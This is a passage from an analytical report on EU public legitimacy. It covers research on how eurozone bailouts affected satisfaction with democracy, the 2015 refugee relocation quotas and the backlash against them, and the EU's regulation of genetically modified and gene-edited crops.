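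Armingeon and colleagues followed this up using 26 Eurobarometer surveys from all 28 member states between 2002 and 2014. They counted people as "detached" if they were dissatisfied with democracy both in their own country and in the EU.

| Country | Outside conditions | Detached, 2006–07 | Detached, 2013–14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | ECB letter 2011, bank loan 2012 | 17% | 63% |
| Greece | Loans from 2010 | 31% | 72% |
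| Cyprus | Loan 2013 | 23% | 60% |
| Portugal | Loan 2011 | 45% | 72% |
| Italy | ECB letter 2011 | 34% | 58% |
| Slovenia | No loan | 28% | 50% |
| Ireland | Loan 2010 | 14% | 34% |
| Latvia (outside the euro until 2014) | Loan 2008 | 25% | 30% |
| Germany | None | 32% | 27% |

To estimate what would have happened in Greece without internal devaluation, they used the synthetic control method. No single country resembles Greece closely enough for a fair comparison, so the method builds an artificial one out of several real countries:

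1. Choose countries that did not experience the event. Here these were eurozone members whose labour costs had not fallen.
2. Give each country a weight, so that their weighted average follows Greece as closely as possible in the years before the event.
3. Keep the weights fixed and calculate the same average for the years after it.
4. Treat the gap between the real Greece and this "synthetic Greece" as the effect of the event.

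Suppose that 40% of Greeks were detached before the crisis, compared with 30% of people in country A and 50% in country B. Weighting A and B equally gives a synthetic Greece of also 40%. If A then stays at 30% and B rises to 54%, synthetic Greece reaches 42%. If the real Greece reaches 75%, the estimated effect is 33 percentage points.

In the study, the detached share rose to almost 80% in Greece but stayed at about 30% in synthetic Greece, the estimate built from comparison countries. None of those countries had a depression like Greece's, so the gap includes the effect of lost jobs as well as any effect of lost autonomy.

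Armingeon and colleagues used Latvia to try to separate the effect of economic hardship from the effect of a government having no choice. Latvia also forced down wages and prices, but it was outside the euro and could have devalued its currency instead. The detached share there moved between 25% and 40%, while in a synthetic Latvia made up of eurozone countries with falling labour costs it peaked at around 60% in 2013. The researchers infer that Latvians minded less because their government had a choice. But Latvia had also taken a loan with conditions from the IMF and the EU in 2008, and by 2011 its economy was growing again while Greece's was still shrinking, so Latvians may have been more content because the worst was over. The researchers also mention that Latvians might tolerate hardship better, but they had no data to test this.

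The regression analysis controls for unemployment, which makes it better evidence that lost autonomy had an effect. Inside the eurozone, a 10-point fall in an index of labour costs was associated with a rise of about 8 points in the detached share. Outside it, falling labour costs had no systematic effect. However, the index is in euros, so outside the eurozone it also falls when a currency loses value, as the pound did. Devaluation raises import prices but does not cut wages in the local currency. The contrast may therefore reflect a dislike of pay cuts as much as of outside control.

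### When did people notice?

Joining the euro limited what governments could do from the start, yet satisfaction with democracy rose during the boom that followed. This is puzzling if people care about their government's autonomy. Ruiz-Rufino and Alonso argue that most people did not see the limits until a bailout revealed them. In terms of the six steps, a decade passed between the constraint and most people noticing it.

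The study uses Eurobarometer answers from 152,196 people in 13 eurozone countries between 2002 and 2014. Its difference-in-differences analysis compares the change in one group of countries with the change in another. Average satisfaction with democracy fell from 60% in 2007 to 25% in 2013 in the countries where the troika or the ECB intervened, and from 73% to 69% in the rest of the eurozone. The simple estimate is a loss of 31 points (35 − 4). After controls for budget deficits, earlier satisfaction and each country's existing trend, the estimated loss was 19 points for Greece in 2010, 14 points for the countries affected by 2011, and 10 points when the analysis started from 2012.

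The timing fits their argument. When they repeated the full analysis as if the bailouts had happened in 2009, during the recession but before the first bailout, the effect was practically zero. Greece's first bailout, in 2010, also had no significant effect that year on the other countries that would later need help, so people seem to have reacted only when their own government had to sign a bailout agreement.

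Still, the troika intervened in countries whose economies were getting worse, and the controls may not fully capture this. The main analysis controls for the budget deficit, and one check adds household income, but neither includes unemployment, which passed a quarter of the workforce in Greece and Spain. Ruiz-Rufino and Alonso also expected the gap to widen as bailouts accumulated, but their estimates shrank, though the group of affected countries changed between 2010 and 2011.

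Germany is their main example of austerity by choice. Its government held down wages through labour reforms between 2003 and 2007, and satisfaction with democracy rose. But German unemployment was falling by the end of that period, so satisfaction would also have risen if people were judging democracy by its economic results.

### Testing the explanation on individuals

Ruiz-Rufino and Alonso used the dates of the bailouts to infer whether people saw their government as free to choose, because the surveys did not ask. Devine (2019), in *Perceived Government Autonomy, Economic Evaluations, and Political Support During the Eurozone Crisis*, used individual survey answers instead. The European Election Study asked people across the EU how responsible their own government and the EU each were for economic conditions. Devine treated those who held the EU more responsible as people who saw their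 government as constrained. If lost autonomy reduced political support, these people should have been less satisfied with democracy or trusted their parliament less.

People who held the EU more responsible did not differ significantly from others in their views of democracy, either among about 17,700 respondents in 2009 or among 20,800 in 2014. In a few countries they were more positive. In 2009 the odds of being satisfied with democracy were about 1.4 times higher among Italians and Portuguese who held the EU more responsible, and in 2014 Greeks who did so were more likely to trust their parliament. People who blame Brussels may blame their own politicians less. A Portuguese survey of 803 people in 2012, a year after the bailout, also found no effect.

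Views of the economy strongly affected trust in national parliaments. In 2014, each step towards "a lot worse" on a five-point scale of how the economy had changed in the past year reduced the odds of trusting the national parliament by about 28%. Each step on a similar question about the coming year reduced them by about 34%.

This is the most direct evidence against the lost autonomy explanation, but whom people hold responsible for the economy is an imperfect measure of whether they think their government lacked a choice. A Greek who blamed Athens and Brussels equally might still have resented having no say, yet Devine would have counted her among those who saw no constraint. If nearly everyone in a country noticed the troika, comparing its citizens with one another would miss much of the effect. Disgust with parliament may also make people gloomy about the economy. Devine acknowledges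 that the measure is a proxy and that surveys taken at one moment cannot settle cause and effect.

Portugal allowed a stronger test of whether a bailout reduced trust, because EU finance ministers approved its loan on 16 May 2011, while Eurobarometer was interviewing people there. Devine and Turnbull-Dugarte compared 803 people interviewed on or before that day with 245 interviewed afterwards. Trust in the national parliament was 6.8 percentage points lower in the later group, a large drop when only 27% of the whole sample trusted it. The later group also rated the economy worse, especially its prospects. Trust in the EU did not change significantly.

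The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from almost nothing to 13 points. The later respondents were also 12 years younger on average, and a general election was less than three weeks away. Devine and Turnbull-Dugarte adjusted for age, education, occupation and gender, and found no similar drop in the other member states except Malta, where a strike was in the news. The announcement probably did some damage, but the exact figure is not reliable.

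Researchers used averages for all member states from 2005 to 2015 to estimate how much of the damage came through economic pessimism. Their method, mediation analysis, estimates how far an event changes an intermediate factor, here people's view of the economy, and how far that factor then changes the outcome. Intervention lowered satisfaction with democracy by 0.44 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Only about a third of that drop, roughly 0.15 points, came through views of the economy. By comparison, a seven-percentage-point rise in unemployment, about what Greece suffered between 2011 and 2012, lowered satisfaction by 0.18 points, all of it through views of the economy.

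The other two thirds of the effect of intervention could come from lost autonomy, anger at corruption that the crisis exposed, dislike of the particular cuts, or errors in the data. Devine and Turnbull-Dugarte do not claim to know how much each contributes. Their result does rule out the simplest version of the bad results explanation, in which a bailout lowers satisfaction only by making people think worse of the economy.

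### Did the damage last?

*Eurozone bailouts and national democracy* (Schraff and Schimmelfennig, 2019) used a newer version of synthetic control that can handle several countries whose bailouts began at different times. It found that bailouts lowered satisfaction with democracy and turnout, but that the effects vanished after several years. Devine, summarising these results, writes that satisfaction took six years to recover, and that the loss was considerable in Spain and Greece but almost absent in Ireland and Portugal. The loss was also much smaller than earlier studies had estimated.

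The finding for Portugal is consistent with the sudden drop of May 2011, since a shock can be real but short-lived. It does show how much the conclusion depends on the comparison. The detached share in Portugal rose by 27 points, but attitudes may have been worsening in a synthetic Portugal too.

Schraff and Schimmelfennig found that attitudes recovered even though the quality of national democratic institutions kept deteriorating. They conclude that economic results influence satisfaction more than the democratic process does. The recovery isn't decisive evidence for this, because Ireland, Spain and Portugal all left their programmes between December 2013 and May 2014, about when their economies improved. Autonomy and prosperity fell together and partly recovered together, so it is hard to tell which one affected attitudes.

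A better test would be a country with strict outside conditions and a quick recovery, or one with a deep slump and no outside conditions. Ireland comes close to the first, and its small loss of satisfaction favours the bad results explanation. Slovenia, which never took a bailout loan, comes close to the second, and its detached share rose slightly more than Ireland's. But EU institutions were pressing Slovenia to repair its banks, so its government was not entirely free either.

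Experiments can separate the causes more cleanly by describing the same cuts to everyone and varying who demanded them. Alonso, who with Ruiz-Rufino had argued for the lost autonomy explanation, ran such a survey experiment in Spain with Ignacio Sánchez-Cuenca. According to Devine and Turnbull-Dugarte's summary, the austerity policies made people less satisfied, and they cared little whether the EU had asked for them. This matches the experiments on invented EU decisions, where disagreement with a decision mattered far more than how it was made. The research still lacks a survey that interviewed the same people before and after a real bailout and asked them whether their government could have done anything else.

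People can also be dissatisfied with how democracy works and still support it. Devine and Turnbull-Dugarte cite Cordero and Simón, who found that support for democracy as a principle rose in countries under intervention. Many Greeks and Spaniards who said they were dissatisfied may have wanted more democracy.

### What happened to trust in the EU?

Most of these studies measure people's views of national democracy, though the EU had helped to set the bailout conditions. Support for the EU fell as well. The share of Greeks who thought membership was a good thing dropped from 62% in autumn 2007 to 38% in spring 2011, according to LSE EUROPP's *The EU may have a democratic deficit* (2013). However, Armingeon and Ceka (2014) found that austerity imposed by the EU explained less of the decline in support than trust in national governments did. People who know little about the EU seem to judge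 it partly by how they feel about politicians at home, so some of the anger at the EU was probably anger at the Greek or Spanish government.

Average trust in the EU collapsed during the crisis and stood at 33% in the spring 2016 Eurobarometer. It rose to 42% in 2018 and 52% in spring 2025, its highest level since 2007. Lower unemployment probably helped, and the EU's responses to the pandemic and to Russia's invasion of Ukraine may have helped too, so the recovery cannot be attributed to the end of the bailouts alone. Even at the height of the crisis, support for the euro stayed high in the countries under pressure. Under Easton's theory, we would expect this pattern if the crisis had used up specific support, meaning satisfaction with the EU's performance, but not people's underlying goodwill towards it.

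The average is weak evidence about the countries that suffered most. In Pew's 2025 survey, Greeks were far less likely than Germans to trust the EU on AI, but they trusted their own country even less. If the crisis left lasting distrust in Greece, it seems to have hurt national institutions at least as much as the EU.

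## What did the 2015 refugee quotas cost the EU?

In September 2015, four member states had to accept a common asylum rule that their governments had just voted against, whereas the bailout countries had at least signed the agreements that bound them. Many voters in the four states cared intensely about asylum. If outvoting a national majority damages the EU's public legitimacy, the damage should be visible in this case.

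### What the ministers decided

In 2015 hundreds of thousands of people reached Greece and Italy by sea, many of them fleeing war. Under the EU's Dublin Regulation, the first member state that asylum seekers enter normally has to handle their applications, so most of the work fell to those two countries. On 22 September the EU's interior ministers agreed to move 120,000 asylum seekers to other member states over two years. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2015/1601* (2015) set each country's share of the first 66,000 and kept 54,000 in reserve. It covered only people from countries whose nationals had an asylum success rate of at least 75% across the EU. A receiving state got €6,000 per person and could turn someone away only on grounds such as a danger to national security.

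The quotas were small. Hungary's share of the first group was 1,294 people, about one for every 7,600 inhabitants, in a year when it registered nearly 400,000 refugees, most of them on their way to Austria and Germany. The Commission had originally meant the 54,000 places for moving people from Hungary to other member states. The Hungarian government refused because it did not want to be responsible for their applications, so Hungary became a receiving country instead.

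The ministers used an emergency clause in the treaties, which requires them only to consult the European Parliament. In June, EU leaders had promised to decide by consensus how to share out an earlier group of 40,000 people. In September, 13 days after the Commission's proposal, the chair tried for consensus again and failed, and several countries asked for a vote, according to the Luxembourg Presidency of the Council of the EU (2015). The chair, Jean Asselborn, told reporters that the countries had accepted their numbers "on a voluntary basis", and that no state had the right to reject a decision taken by qualified majority.

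In a Eurobarometer survey that month, 78% of respondents across the EU wanted member states to share asylum seekers more evenly, but only about a third of Czechs and Slovaks did.

### Counting the votes

Denmark and the United Kingdom had opt-outs from EU asylum policy, and Ireland, which had a similar right, had not yet joined the scheme. That left 25 voting states. EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2008) applies the ordinary thresholds to the remaining states when some members do not take part. The proposal therefore needed 14 states (25 × 0.55 = 13.75) with at least 65% of the 25 states' population. The populations below are the official figures for votes in 2015, from the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 9 December 2014 amending the Council's Rules of Procedure* (2014).

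| | States | Population | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed to pass | 14 | 281.5 million | 65% |
| In favour | 20 | 382.0 million | 88.2% |
| Against: Czechia, Hungary, Romania, Slovakia | 4 | 45.6 million | 10.5% |
| Abstained: Finland | 1 | 5.5 million | 1.3% |

The opponents could have blocked the decision with 12 states, which would have left fewer than 14 in favour, or with four states that had more than 35% of the population (151.6 million people). They had four states but were 106 million people short. Finland's abstention counted against the proposal but barely changed the totals.

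Poland and the Baltic states had also been among the main critics of compulsory quotas before the vote, according to Gniazdowski (2015), *Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Romania, ‘no’ to allocating refugee quotas*. If all four and Finland had joined the opponents, the nine states, with 22% of the population, would still have fallen short of a blocking minority, both in number and in share of population.

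Poland's government had resisted the plan until a few weeks before the vote, then agreed to take 5,082 people and up to 2,500 more. One minister explained that "Poland would anyway have been outvoted", according to Dempsey's *Understanding Central Europe’s Opposition to Refugees* (2015). The vote count therefore understates how many governments disliked the rule. The four that voted no also knew they would lose. Gniazdowski thinks they wanted to avoid a unanimous decision because it would have made it harder to resist further quotas later.

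### Who obeyed

Slovakia and Hungary asked the Court of Justice to annul the quota decision. Czechia and Romania said they would abide by it, and Gniazdowski expected Hungary to do so too. Countries' later behaviour did not closely match their votes.

| Country | Vote | Share of the first 66,000 | People taken in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | For | 5,082 | 0 |
| Romania | Against | 2,475 | About 700 |
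| Czechia | Against | 1,591 | 12 |
| Hungary | Against | 1,294 | 0 |
| Slovakia | Against | 802 | 16 |

Law and Justice, a nationalist party that had opposed the quotas, won Poland's election a month after the vote. In December 2015 Poland offered to take 100 people, but it took none and made no further offer. It also supported Slovakia and Hungary in court. Poland had voted for the quotas and ended up with the largest unmet quota of the five countries, while Romania had voted against them and partly complied. A change of government seems to have affected compliance more than being outvoted did.

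The refusals explain only a small part of the scheme's failure. The European Court of Auditors' *Migration management in Greece and Italy* (2019) combines this scheme with the earlier one for 40,000 people. Of the 160,000 people originally planned, member states legally committed to take 98,256, and they took 34,705. Much of the difference between the planned and committed numbers comes from a 2016 EU deal with Turkey, after which member states could use the reserved places for Syrians still in Turkey.

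The auditors attributed the low number of relocations mainly to Greece and Italy, which at first could not identify and register the people who qualified. The September decision required Poland, Hungary and Czechia to take about 8,000 people between them, so the total would still have been less than half of the commitment if all three had complied. Their refusal may have discouraged other states, but the auditors' figures can't show that. The Commission defended the scheme by saying that member states had relocated almost everyone eligible, which is consistent with the auditors' finding if few people were ever registered.

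### Two court rulings

The Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed the Slovak and Hungarian case on 6 September 2017, 20 days before the scheme expired. The two governments argued, among other things, that the leaders' June 2015 promise to decide by consensus ruled out a vote. According to the Court's *The Court dismisses the actions brought by Slovakia and Hungary* (2017), that promise concerned the earlier 40,000 people, and leaders cannot change the treaties' voting rules anyway. Because the decision was an emergency measure and not a law, national parliaments had no right to a say and the Council did not have to debate in public. The ruling settled that the decision was legal, but it also confirmed most of what someone who thought the procedure unfair would object to.

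In April 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Commission v Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic* that the three countries had broken EU law. Poland and Hungary had relied on their responsibility for public order, but the Court held that a state could refuse a particular person on evidence about that person, not refuse everyone as a precaution. Czechia's belief that the scheme was not working did not entitle it to stop taking part either. By the time of the judgment, the scheme had been over for two and a half years and the three countries could no longer remedy the breach. The Court imposed no fine. In Hertie School's *2 Questions for Başak Çalı*, the law professor had said of the 2017 ruling, "The law is not enough when political support behind it crumbles."

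### The Hungarian referendum

On 2 October 2016 Hungary's government asked voters whether the EU should be able to require the settlement of non-Hungarians in Hungary without the Hungarian parliament's consent. XpatLoop's *Migrant Quota Referendum’s Final Results Disclosed By National Election CTTEE* (2016) reports that 98.4% of the valid votes were No. But the referendum was invalid, because only 3.42 million of the 8.27 million eligible voters (41.3%) cast a valid vote, and more than half had to.

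Some opposition parties had told their supporters to stay at home, and others had told them to spoil their ballots. About 6% of ballots were invalid. Even if all of them had been valid, participation would have reached only 44%. The result therefore shows that about 41% of the electorate voted to reject the quota, but it gives little indication of whether the rest were boycotting the vote, indifferent, or in favour of the EU's plan.

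Hungary's government declared that "Hungary has decided" and proposed a constitutional amendment against EU quotas. The amendment fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed in parliament. Even Jobbik, a far-right opposition party that had called for a quota referendum before the government, did not support it. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, passed a similar amendment in 2018 after winning another large majority.

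### Quota, arrivals or campaign?

Within about a year, large numbers of refugees passed through Hungary, the EU adopted the quota, and the Hungarian government ran a long campaign against both. Any of these could have turned Hungarians against the EU's decision.

*No Country for Asylum Seekers* (Gessler, Tóth and Wachs, 2021) measured the effect of the refugees' presence. It used news reports and social media to identify 51 towns and villages through which refugees had travelled in 2015, often only once, and compared them with about 3,100 others. It left out Budapest and controlled for income, unemployment, education, population and earlier votes. The share of eligible voters who voted No was 3.5 percentage points higher in the places that refugees had passed through. The gap was 1.7 points when the researchers compared places in the same county and allowed for closeness to a border. Both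 gaps are small compared with the overall No vote, so most of that vote must have had other causes.

The quota or the campaign could explain that, but this method can't separate them, because both reached the whole country. The timing of news coverage helps somewhat. Bognár, Sik and Surányi (2018), in *The case of Hungary*, counted online articles that mentioned the quota. Few appeared when the Commission first suggested the idea in May 2015, and coverage rose sharply only in September, when the refugees were in Hungary and ministers were voting. By mid-October most of the refugees had left, and Bognár and colleagues think an ordinary news story would have ended there. But from early November, when Fidesz began to collect signatures against the quota, weekly coverage was back at about twice its average.

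Bognár and colleagues call this technique a "moral panic button" that the government could press whenever it needed to. The government used billboards, a questionnaire posted to every adult, and public television that mostly gave its side. In parliament no party thought the quota was a good answer, although some on the left would have accepted it as a temporary measure. Bognár and colleagues conclude that the issue was very salient in Hungary but had no real public debate, because the government dominated both parliament and the media.

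This makes it difficult to treat the referendum as a national public's independent verdict on an EU rule. Not all of the hostility was manufactured, since Hungarians had for years been less tolerant of immigrants than most Europeans. But on the whole they had not been hostile to the EU's authority. In the 2013 round of the International Social Survey Programme, about twice as many Hungarians agreed as disagreed that their country should follow EU decisions even when it did not agree with them, while Czechs and Latvians clearly leaned the other way. That question comes unusually close to measuring public legitimacy.

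Gessler and colleagues report that Hungarians' general view of the EU stayed stable through the crisis and the referendum. They describe the campaign as critical of the EU's position on refugees but not anti-European, since the government claimed to be defending Europe. Bognár and colleagues describe the campaign's message as anti-EU. If so, opinion of the EU could still have stayed stable because voters took in what it said about refugees and ignored its criticism of Brussels.

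Hungary's Fidesz government had built a fence and fought the quota in court, but some Hungarians still blamed Fidesz and switched to Jobbik, a party further to the right. Between the 2014 and 2018 elections, Fidesz lost about 2 percentage points in the places refugees had passed through, relative to other places, and Jobbik gained about 2. The right as a whole neither gained nor lost there. No such shift happened between 2010 and 2014, which makes it more likely that the events of 2015 caused it.

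### Czech opinion

Few refugees entered Czechia, so large arrivals, one of the three causes, were absent there. During the crisis the polling agency STEM found that only 38% of Czechs would vote to join the EU if they could choose again, the lowest figure since the country joined in 2004. Romea's *Three-fifths of Czechs against EU membership because of refugee reception quotas* attributes this to the quotas, but the poll supports only a weaker claim, that people who feared refugees were much more likely to feel uneasy about membership. STEM's analysts connected the two.

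The decline had also begun long before the quota. Czechs were evenly split on membership in spring 2011, and opponents had outnumbered supporters ever since. More worrying for the EU, satisfaction was falling fastest among people who had been relatively well disposed to it, such as centrists and voters on the right. That pattern fits the early stages of a loss of diffuse support, or lasting goodwill, though one poll cannot show how long the drop lasted. Czech politicians from nearly every party were attacking the quota at the time, so, as in Hungary, its effect is hard to separate from that of the campaign against it.

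Support for leaving the EU is now lower in both countries than it was in 2013. Economic recovery and the example of Brexit probably contributed, and their effect could be hiding lingering resentment of the quota.

### How far the backlash got

Five of the six steps towards a backlash are easy to find, though they came in an unusual order. Politicians mobilised early and did much to draw attention to the rule. In Slovakia, 6,000 people marched against quotas in June 2015, three months before ministers voted. Dislike of the quotas was strong and widespread. Voters mostly blamed the EU, although some Hungarians also punished their own government. The result was non-compliance, which went unpunished.

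The quotas legally bound the four states and Poland but barely constrained them in practice. Hungary and Poland took nobody, and Czechia took 12 people. Hardly anyone in these countries had to live with the effects of the quotas, yet opposition to them still dominated politics. People largely objected to the prospect of a permanent system and to the idea that other countries could decide who settled in theirs. In the experiments on invented EU decisions, being outvoted lowered ratings by only a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, but those experiments did not include a national government repeatedly telling its voters that they had been overruled.

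Campaigning on the issue did not reliably win votes. Slovakia's governing party, Smer, took a hard line, hoping to govern alone again after the March 2016 election. It lost its majority, and an extreme-right party entered parliament with 8% of the vote.

The EU's largest loss was probably the relocation policy itself. The Commission proposed a permanent relocation system in 2016, but member states still had not agreed on one by late 2019.

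### The 2024 migration pact

In 2024 the EU replaced the old rules with a set of laws known as the Pact on Migration and Asylum. Every member state must help those under the most pressure, in proportion to its population and the size of its economy, but relocation is no longer compulsory. A government can choose to take in asylum seekers, pay (the reference amount is €20,000 for each person it does not take), or provide staff and equipment.

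The law on sharing responsibility passed with smaller majorities than the AI Act. Parliament approved it by 322 votes to 266, with 31 abstentions, and Hungary and Poland voted against it in the Council. Poland by then had a pro-European government under Donald Tusk, so the opposition went beyond one nationalist party.

The pact has applied since the middle of 2026. For its first year, ministers had agreed on 21,000 relocations or equivalent help, worth €420 million, for Cyprus, Greece, Italy and Spain. Six countries, including Poland and Czechia, could ask for a reduction because of their own migration pressures. Orbán had announced in late 2025 that Hungary would neither take anyone nor pay. Letting states choose how to help meets the objection that outsiders decide who settles in a country, but not the objection that outsiders can make it pay. A court judgment on a refusal under the pact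 may also take years, since the judgment on the refusals that began in 2015 came only in 2020.

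## How did the EU settle its conflict over genetically modified crops?

The 2024 migration pact requires every government to help but lets each choose how. The EU gave governments more freedom over genetically modified (GM) crops, which plant breeders make by altering a plant's genes, for example so that it resists an insect or a weedkiller. Since 2015, any member state has been able to ban the planting of a GM crop that the EU has approved. The dispute that led to this right is the nearest precedent for regulating a contested technology. The EU's procedure was more permissive than most Europeans wanted, the reverse of the usual complaint about Brussels.

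### How a crop gets approved

Nobody may sell or plant a GM crop in the EU without prior approval. The European Commission's *Reviewing the decision-making process on genetically modified organisms (GMOs)* (2015) sets out the main steps:

1. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific agency for food, assesses the risks to health and the environment with help from national scientists.
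2. The Commission drafts a decision to approve or refuse the crop.
3. Representatives of the member states vote on the draft in a committee, by qualified majority.
4. If they neither approve nor reject it, national representatives vote again in an appeal committee.
5. If that vote is also inconclusive, the Commission decides alone.

Deadlock between governments stops a bill in the Council but not a GM approval. Between the 2003 law and the Commission's review in 2015, governments never reached a qualified majority for or against approving a GM crop. Deadlock is rare in other fields. In 2012, committees of this kind deadlocked in only 82 of 1,946 votes.

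The Commission thought it had little choice but to approve crops that EFSA had judged safe. Court rulings oblige it to answer an application within a reasonable time, so it could not wait until governments agreed. The law also lets it consider "other legitimate factors" besides safety, but it did not believe it could defend an EU-wide ban on such crops in court. In February 2014 ministers considered an application to plant maize 1507, a variety that produces its own insecticide. Five governments were in favour, 19 were against and four abstained. Under the voting weights of the time, the 19 fell short of a qualified majority, so the decision stayed with the Commission.

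Governments risked little by voting no, because imports would probably continue anyway. In 2013 the EU imported more than 60% of its plant protein, mostly soya for animal feed, and 90% of those imports came from countries where about nine-tenths of the soya fields were GM. In a debate transcribed by the European Parliament (2015), the responsible commissioner pointed out that farmers used these crops widely "even in the Member States who vote against GMO products". Livestock farmers got their feed, ministers could tell voters they had opposed it, and the Commission took responsibility.

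### Public opposition and the unofficial halt

Eurobarometer has surveyed Europeans on GM food since the 1990s. According to Nanowerk, opponents outnumbered supporters by three to one on average in 2010, and supporters were not a majority in any country. The table shows the share of people with an opinion who thought GM food should be encouraged, and what each country did about planting GM crops.

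| Country | 1996 | 2010 | Planting since 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 66% | 35% | Grows GM maize |
| Portugal | 63% | 37% | Allowed, but almost none by 2024 |
| United Kingdom | 52% | 44% | Opted out except in England |
| Italy | 51% | 24% | Opted out |
| Greece | 49% | 10% | Opted out |
| Germany | 47% | 22% | Opted out |
| France | 43% | 16% | Opted out |
| Austria | 22% | 23% | Opted out |

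Public support tended to be higher in countries that grew GM maize in 2010 than in countries that banned it, though Romania grew it with only 16% support. Even in Spain, most people with an opinion were against GM food. This is the plainest of the four meanings of "against public opinion", since majorities opposed the technology across the union and in every member state.

The food scandals of the 1990s probably contributed to the fall in support. British officials had insisted that people could not catch mad cow disease from beef, but by 1996 the evidence suggested that they could. In 1999 inspectors found dioxin in Belgian meat and eggs. Neither scandal involved GM food, but the US Congressional Research Service's *Agricultural Biotechnology* (2010) links them to a wider loss of trust in food regulators. Favourable opinions from EFSA did less to reassure people who had lost that trust.

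From 1998 a group of member states blocked new approvals of GM products, saying they first wanted stricter rules on labelling and tracing them. No EU body formally adopted this halt. The EU passed the labelling rules in 2003. By January 2004, 22 products were awaiting approval, and in May 2004 the EU resumed approvals with a maize for human consumption.

### The complaint to the World Trade Organization

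American farmers suffered most from the halt. US maize exports to the EU had averaged about $300 million a year in the three years before it, then fell to less than a tenth of that. Exporters could not easily separate the varieties the EU had approved from those it had not.

In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that the EU had stopped approving genetically modified products. WTO members may restrict food imports to protect health, but they must base the restriction on a scientific risk assessment and process applications without undue delay. The EU denied that it had halted approvals. A WTO panel ruled in September 2006 that it had done so from June 1999 to August 2003, according to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the US trade office's record of the case. The panel also found undue delay for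 24 of the 27 products it examined, and found that some member states' bans on products the EU had already approved were not based on a proper risk assessment.

The EU was now bound, as its own members often are, by an outside ruling that most of its public would have disliked. It did not appeal, and the panel had not asked it to change its approval system. But the national bans proved very hard to remove. The panel had found against bans in Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg. In 2009 the Commission asked ministers to make Austria and Hungary lift their bans, and a qualified majority refused. By 2015 nine countries had banned the only GM crop approved for planting in the EU.

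In January 2008 the United States asked the WTO for permission to retaliate, and a month later it agreed to suspend the request. Canada settled with the EU in 2009 and Argentina in 2010, mainly in return for regular talks. USTR still lists the American case as pending. The ruling may have made the EU process applications faster, but it did not lead countries that refused GM crops to grow them.

### Letting countries refuse

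José Manuel Barroso, then president of the Commission, had suggested in 2009 that the EU continue approving crops on scientific grounds but let each country decide whether farmers could plant them. The Commission proposed this in 2010, and the European Parliament and Council adopted it in 2015 as *Directive (EU) 2015/412*.

The directive gives governments two ways to block the planting of a GM crop. A government can ask the company, without giving reasons, to leave the country out of the approval, and the request succeeds unless the company objects within 30 days. If the company objects, or the government acts later, the government can ban planting on "compelling grounds" such as land use, agricultural policy, social and economic effects, or keeping GM material out of other products. The ban may not contradict the EU's assessment of environmental risk, and the government may not stop people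 importing or selling the crop.

The 2015 change allowed governments to be more honest about why they wanted a ban. Before then, a government had to present new evidence of danger, and EFSA had found the existing bans scientifically unjustified, according to World Grain. The Commission's own review observed that most objections in the committees were not really about science. After the change, a government could say that its voters did not want the crop, or that the crop would spoil the market for organic produce, without disputing that it was safe.

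The Commission told Down To Earth that nineteen member states had used the first route before the deadline of 3 October 2015 (*New GMO directive provides necessary legal framework to complex issue*). Belgium's request covered only Wallonia, and the United Kingdom's covered only Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The companies did not object to Germany's requests, according to *National prohibitions*, a page from the German food safety office (BVL). They had little to lose, since their association had already said in a position paper that they would concentrate on countries where governments and farmers wanted the crops (EuropaBio, 2014).

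None of the five countries then growing GM maize opted out, so the bans did not change what farmers planted, according to AgroPages' *19 European countries restricted the cultivation of GE crops* (2015). The planted area shrank anyway, evidently because farmers who were free to plant GM maize had less reason to do so. Farmers grew 148,660 hectares in 2013. Czechia and Slovakia stopped after 2016, according to *Europe*, an article from Inf'OGM, a French news site that follows GM crops. In 2024 Spain had 69,149 hectares and Portugal almost none, Inf'OGM (2024) reports.

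The directive was also supposed to help the countries that wanted GM crops. The Conversation described it as an attempt to free sceptical countries such as Austria to refuse the crops, while potentially letting Spain or England plant ones that the EU had not yet approved. Opponents might stop voting against GM crops for everyone if they no longer feared having them at home. But Farmer's Weekly's *EU countries opt-out of GM crop cultivation* reports that later votes still produced no qualified majority, so the Commission was in the same position as before. Sceptical countries could now refuse GM crops, but willing countries had gained no new ones to plant by 2025, when MON810, a maize that the EU approved in 1998, was still the only GM crop approved for planting, according to Guerrero (2025), in *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*.

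### The law on gene editing

Older GM techniques usually insert genes from an unrelated species. Newer ones can change a plant's own genes at a chosen point, or add a gene from a plant it could cross with naturally. In 2018 the Court of Justice ruled that the EU's GM law also covered plants edited in these ways, so they faced the same approval process, which hardly ever led to permission to plant.

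In 2023 the Commission proposed separate rules. Parliament and the Council agreed on a text in December 2025 and adopted it on 17 June 2026. According to the European Commission, the law has been in force since 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028. Until then the old GM rules cover these plants.

The law creates two categories. Category 1 covers plants with a limited number of changes that could also have come about through conventional breeding. Once officials have verified this, the law treats them like ordinary plants. Category 2 covers plants with more extensive changes, which still need a risk assessment and approval. *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, Europe Sun's reprint of Parliament's announcement, reports that members of Parliament insisted on keeping herbicide-tolerant and insecticide-producing plants out of category 1. Organic farmers may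 not use plants from either category.

Elected politicians took this decision by qualified majority and a vote in Parliament, whereas the Commission had approved most GM products alone after a deadlock. The law may also be closer to public opinion than the earlier approvals were. In the 2010 Eurobarometer, 55% of people with an opinion supported apples given a disease-resistance gene from wild apples, while 33% supported apples given one from another species, such as a bacterium. Interviewers told respondents that both kinds would need less pesticide, so the difference seems to be due to the source of the gene. But the survey is 16 years old, and few people then had heard a campaign against gene editing.

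There may well be a new conflict now. AgNavigator's *EU embraces 'product-based' gene editing rules* (2026) reports that seed companies welcomed the law while campaign groups called it deregulation by the back door, and it predicts a new phase of political and market resistance. Governments may still ban the planting of category 2 plants, as ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture* notes. The 2015 directive ended the earlier conflict by giving governments the right to ban planting, but they cannot use it against category 1 plants, which are exempt from GM law, even where voters most dislike them.

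### What the settlement cost, and why it was possible

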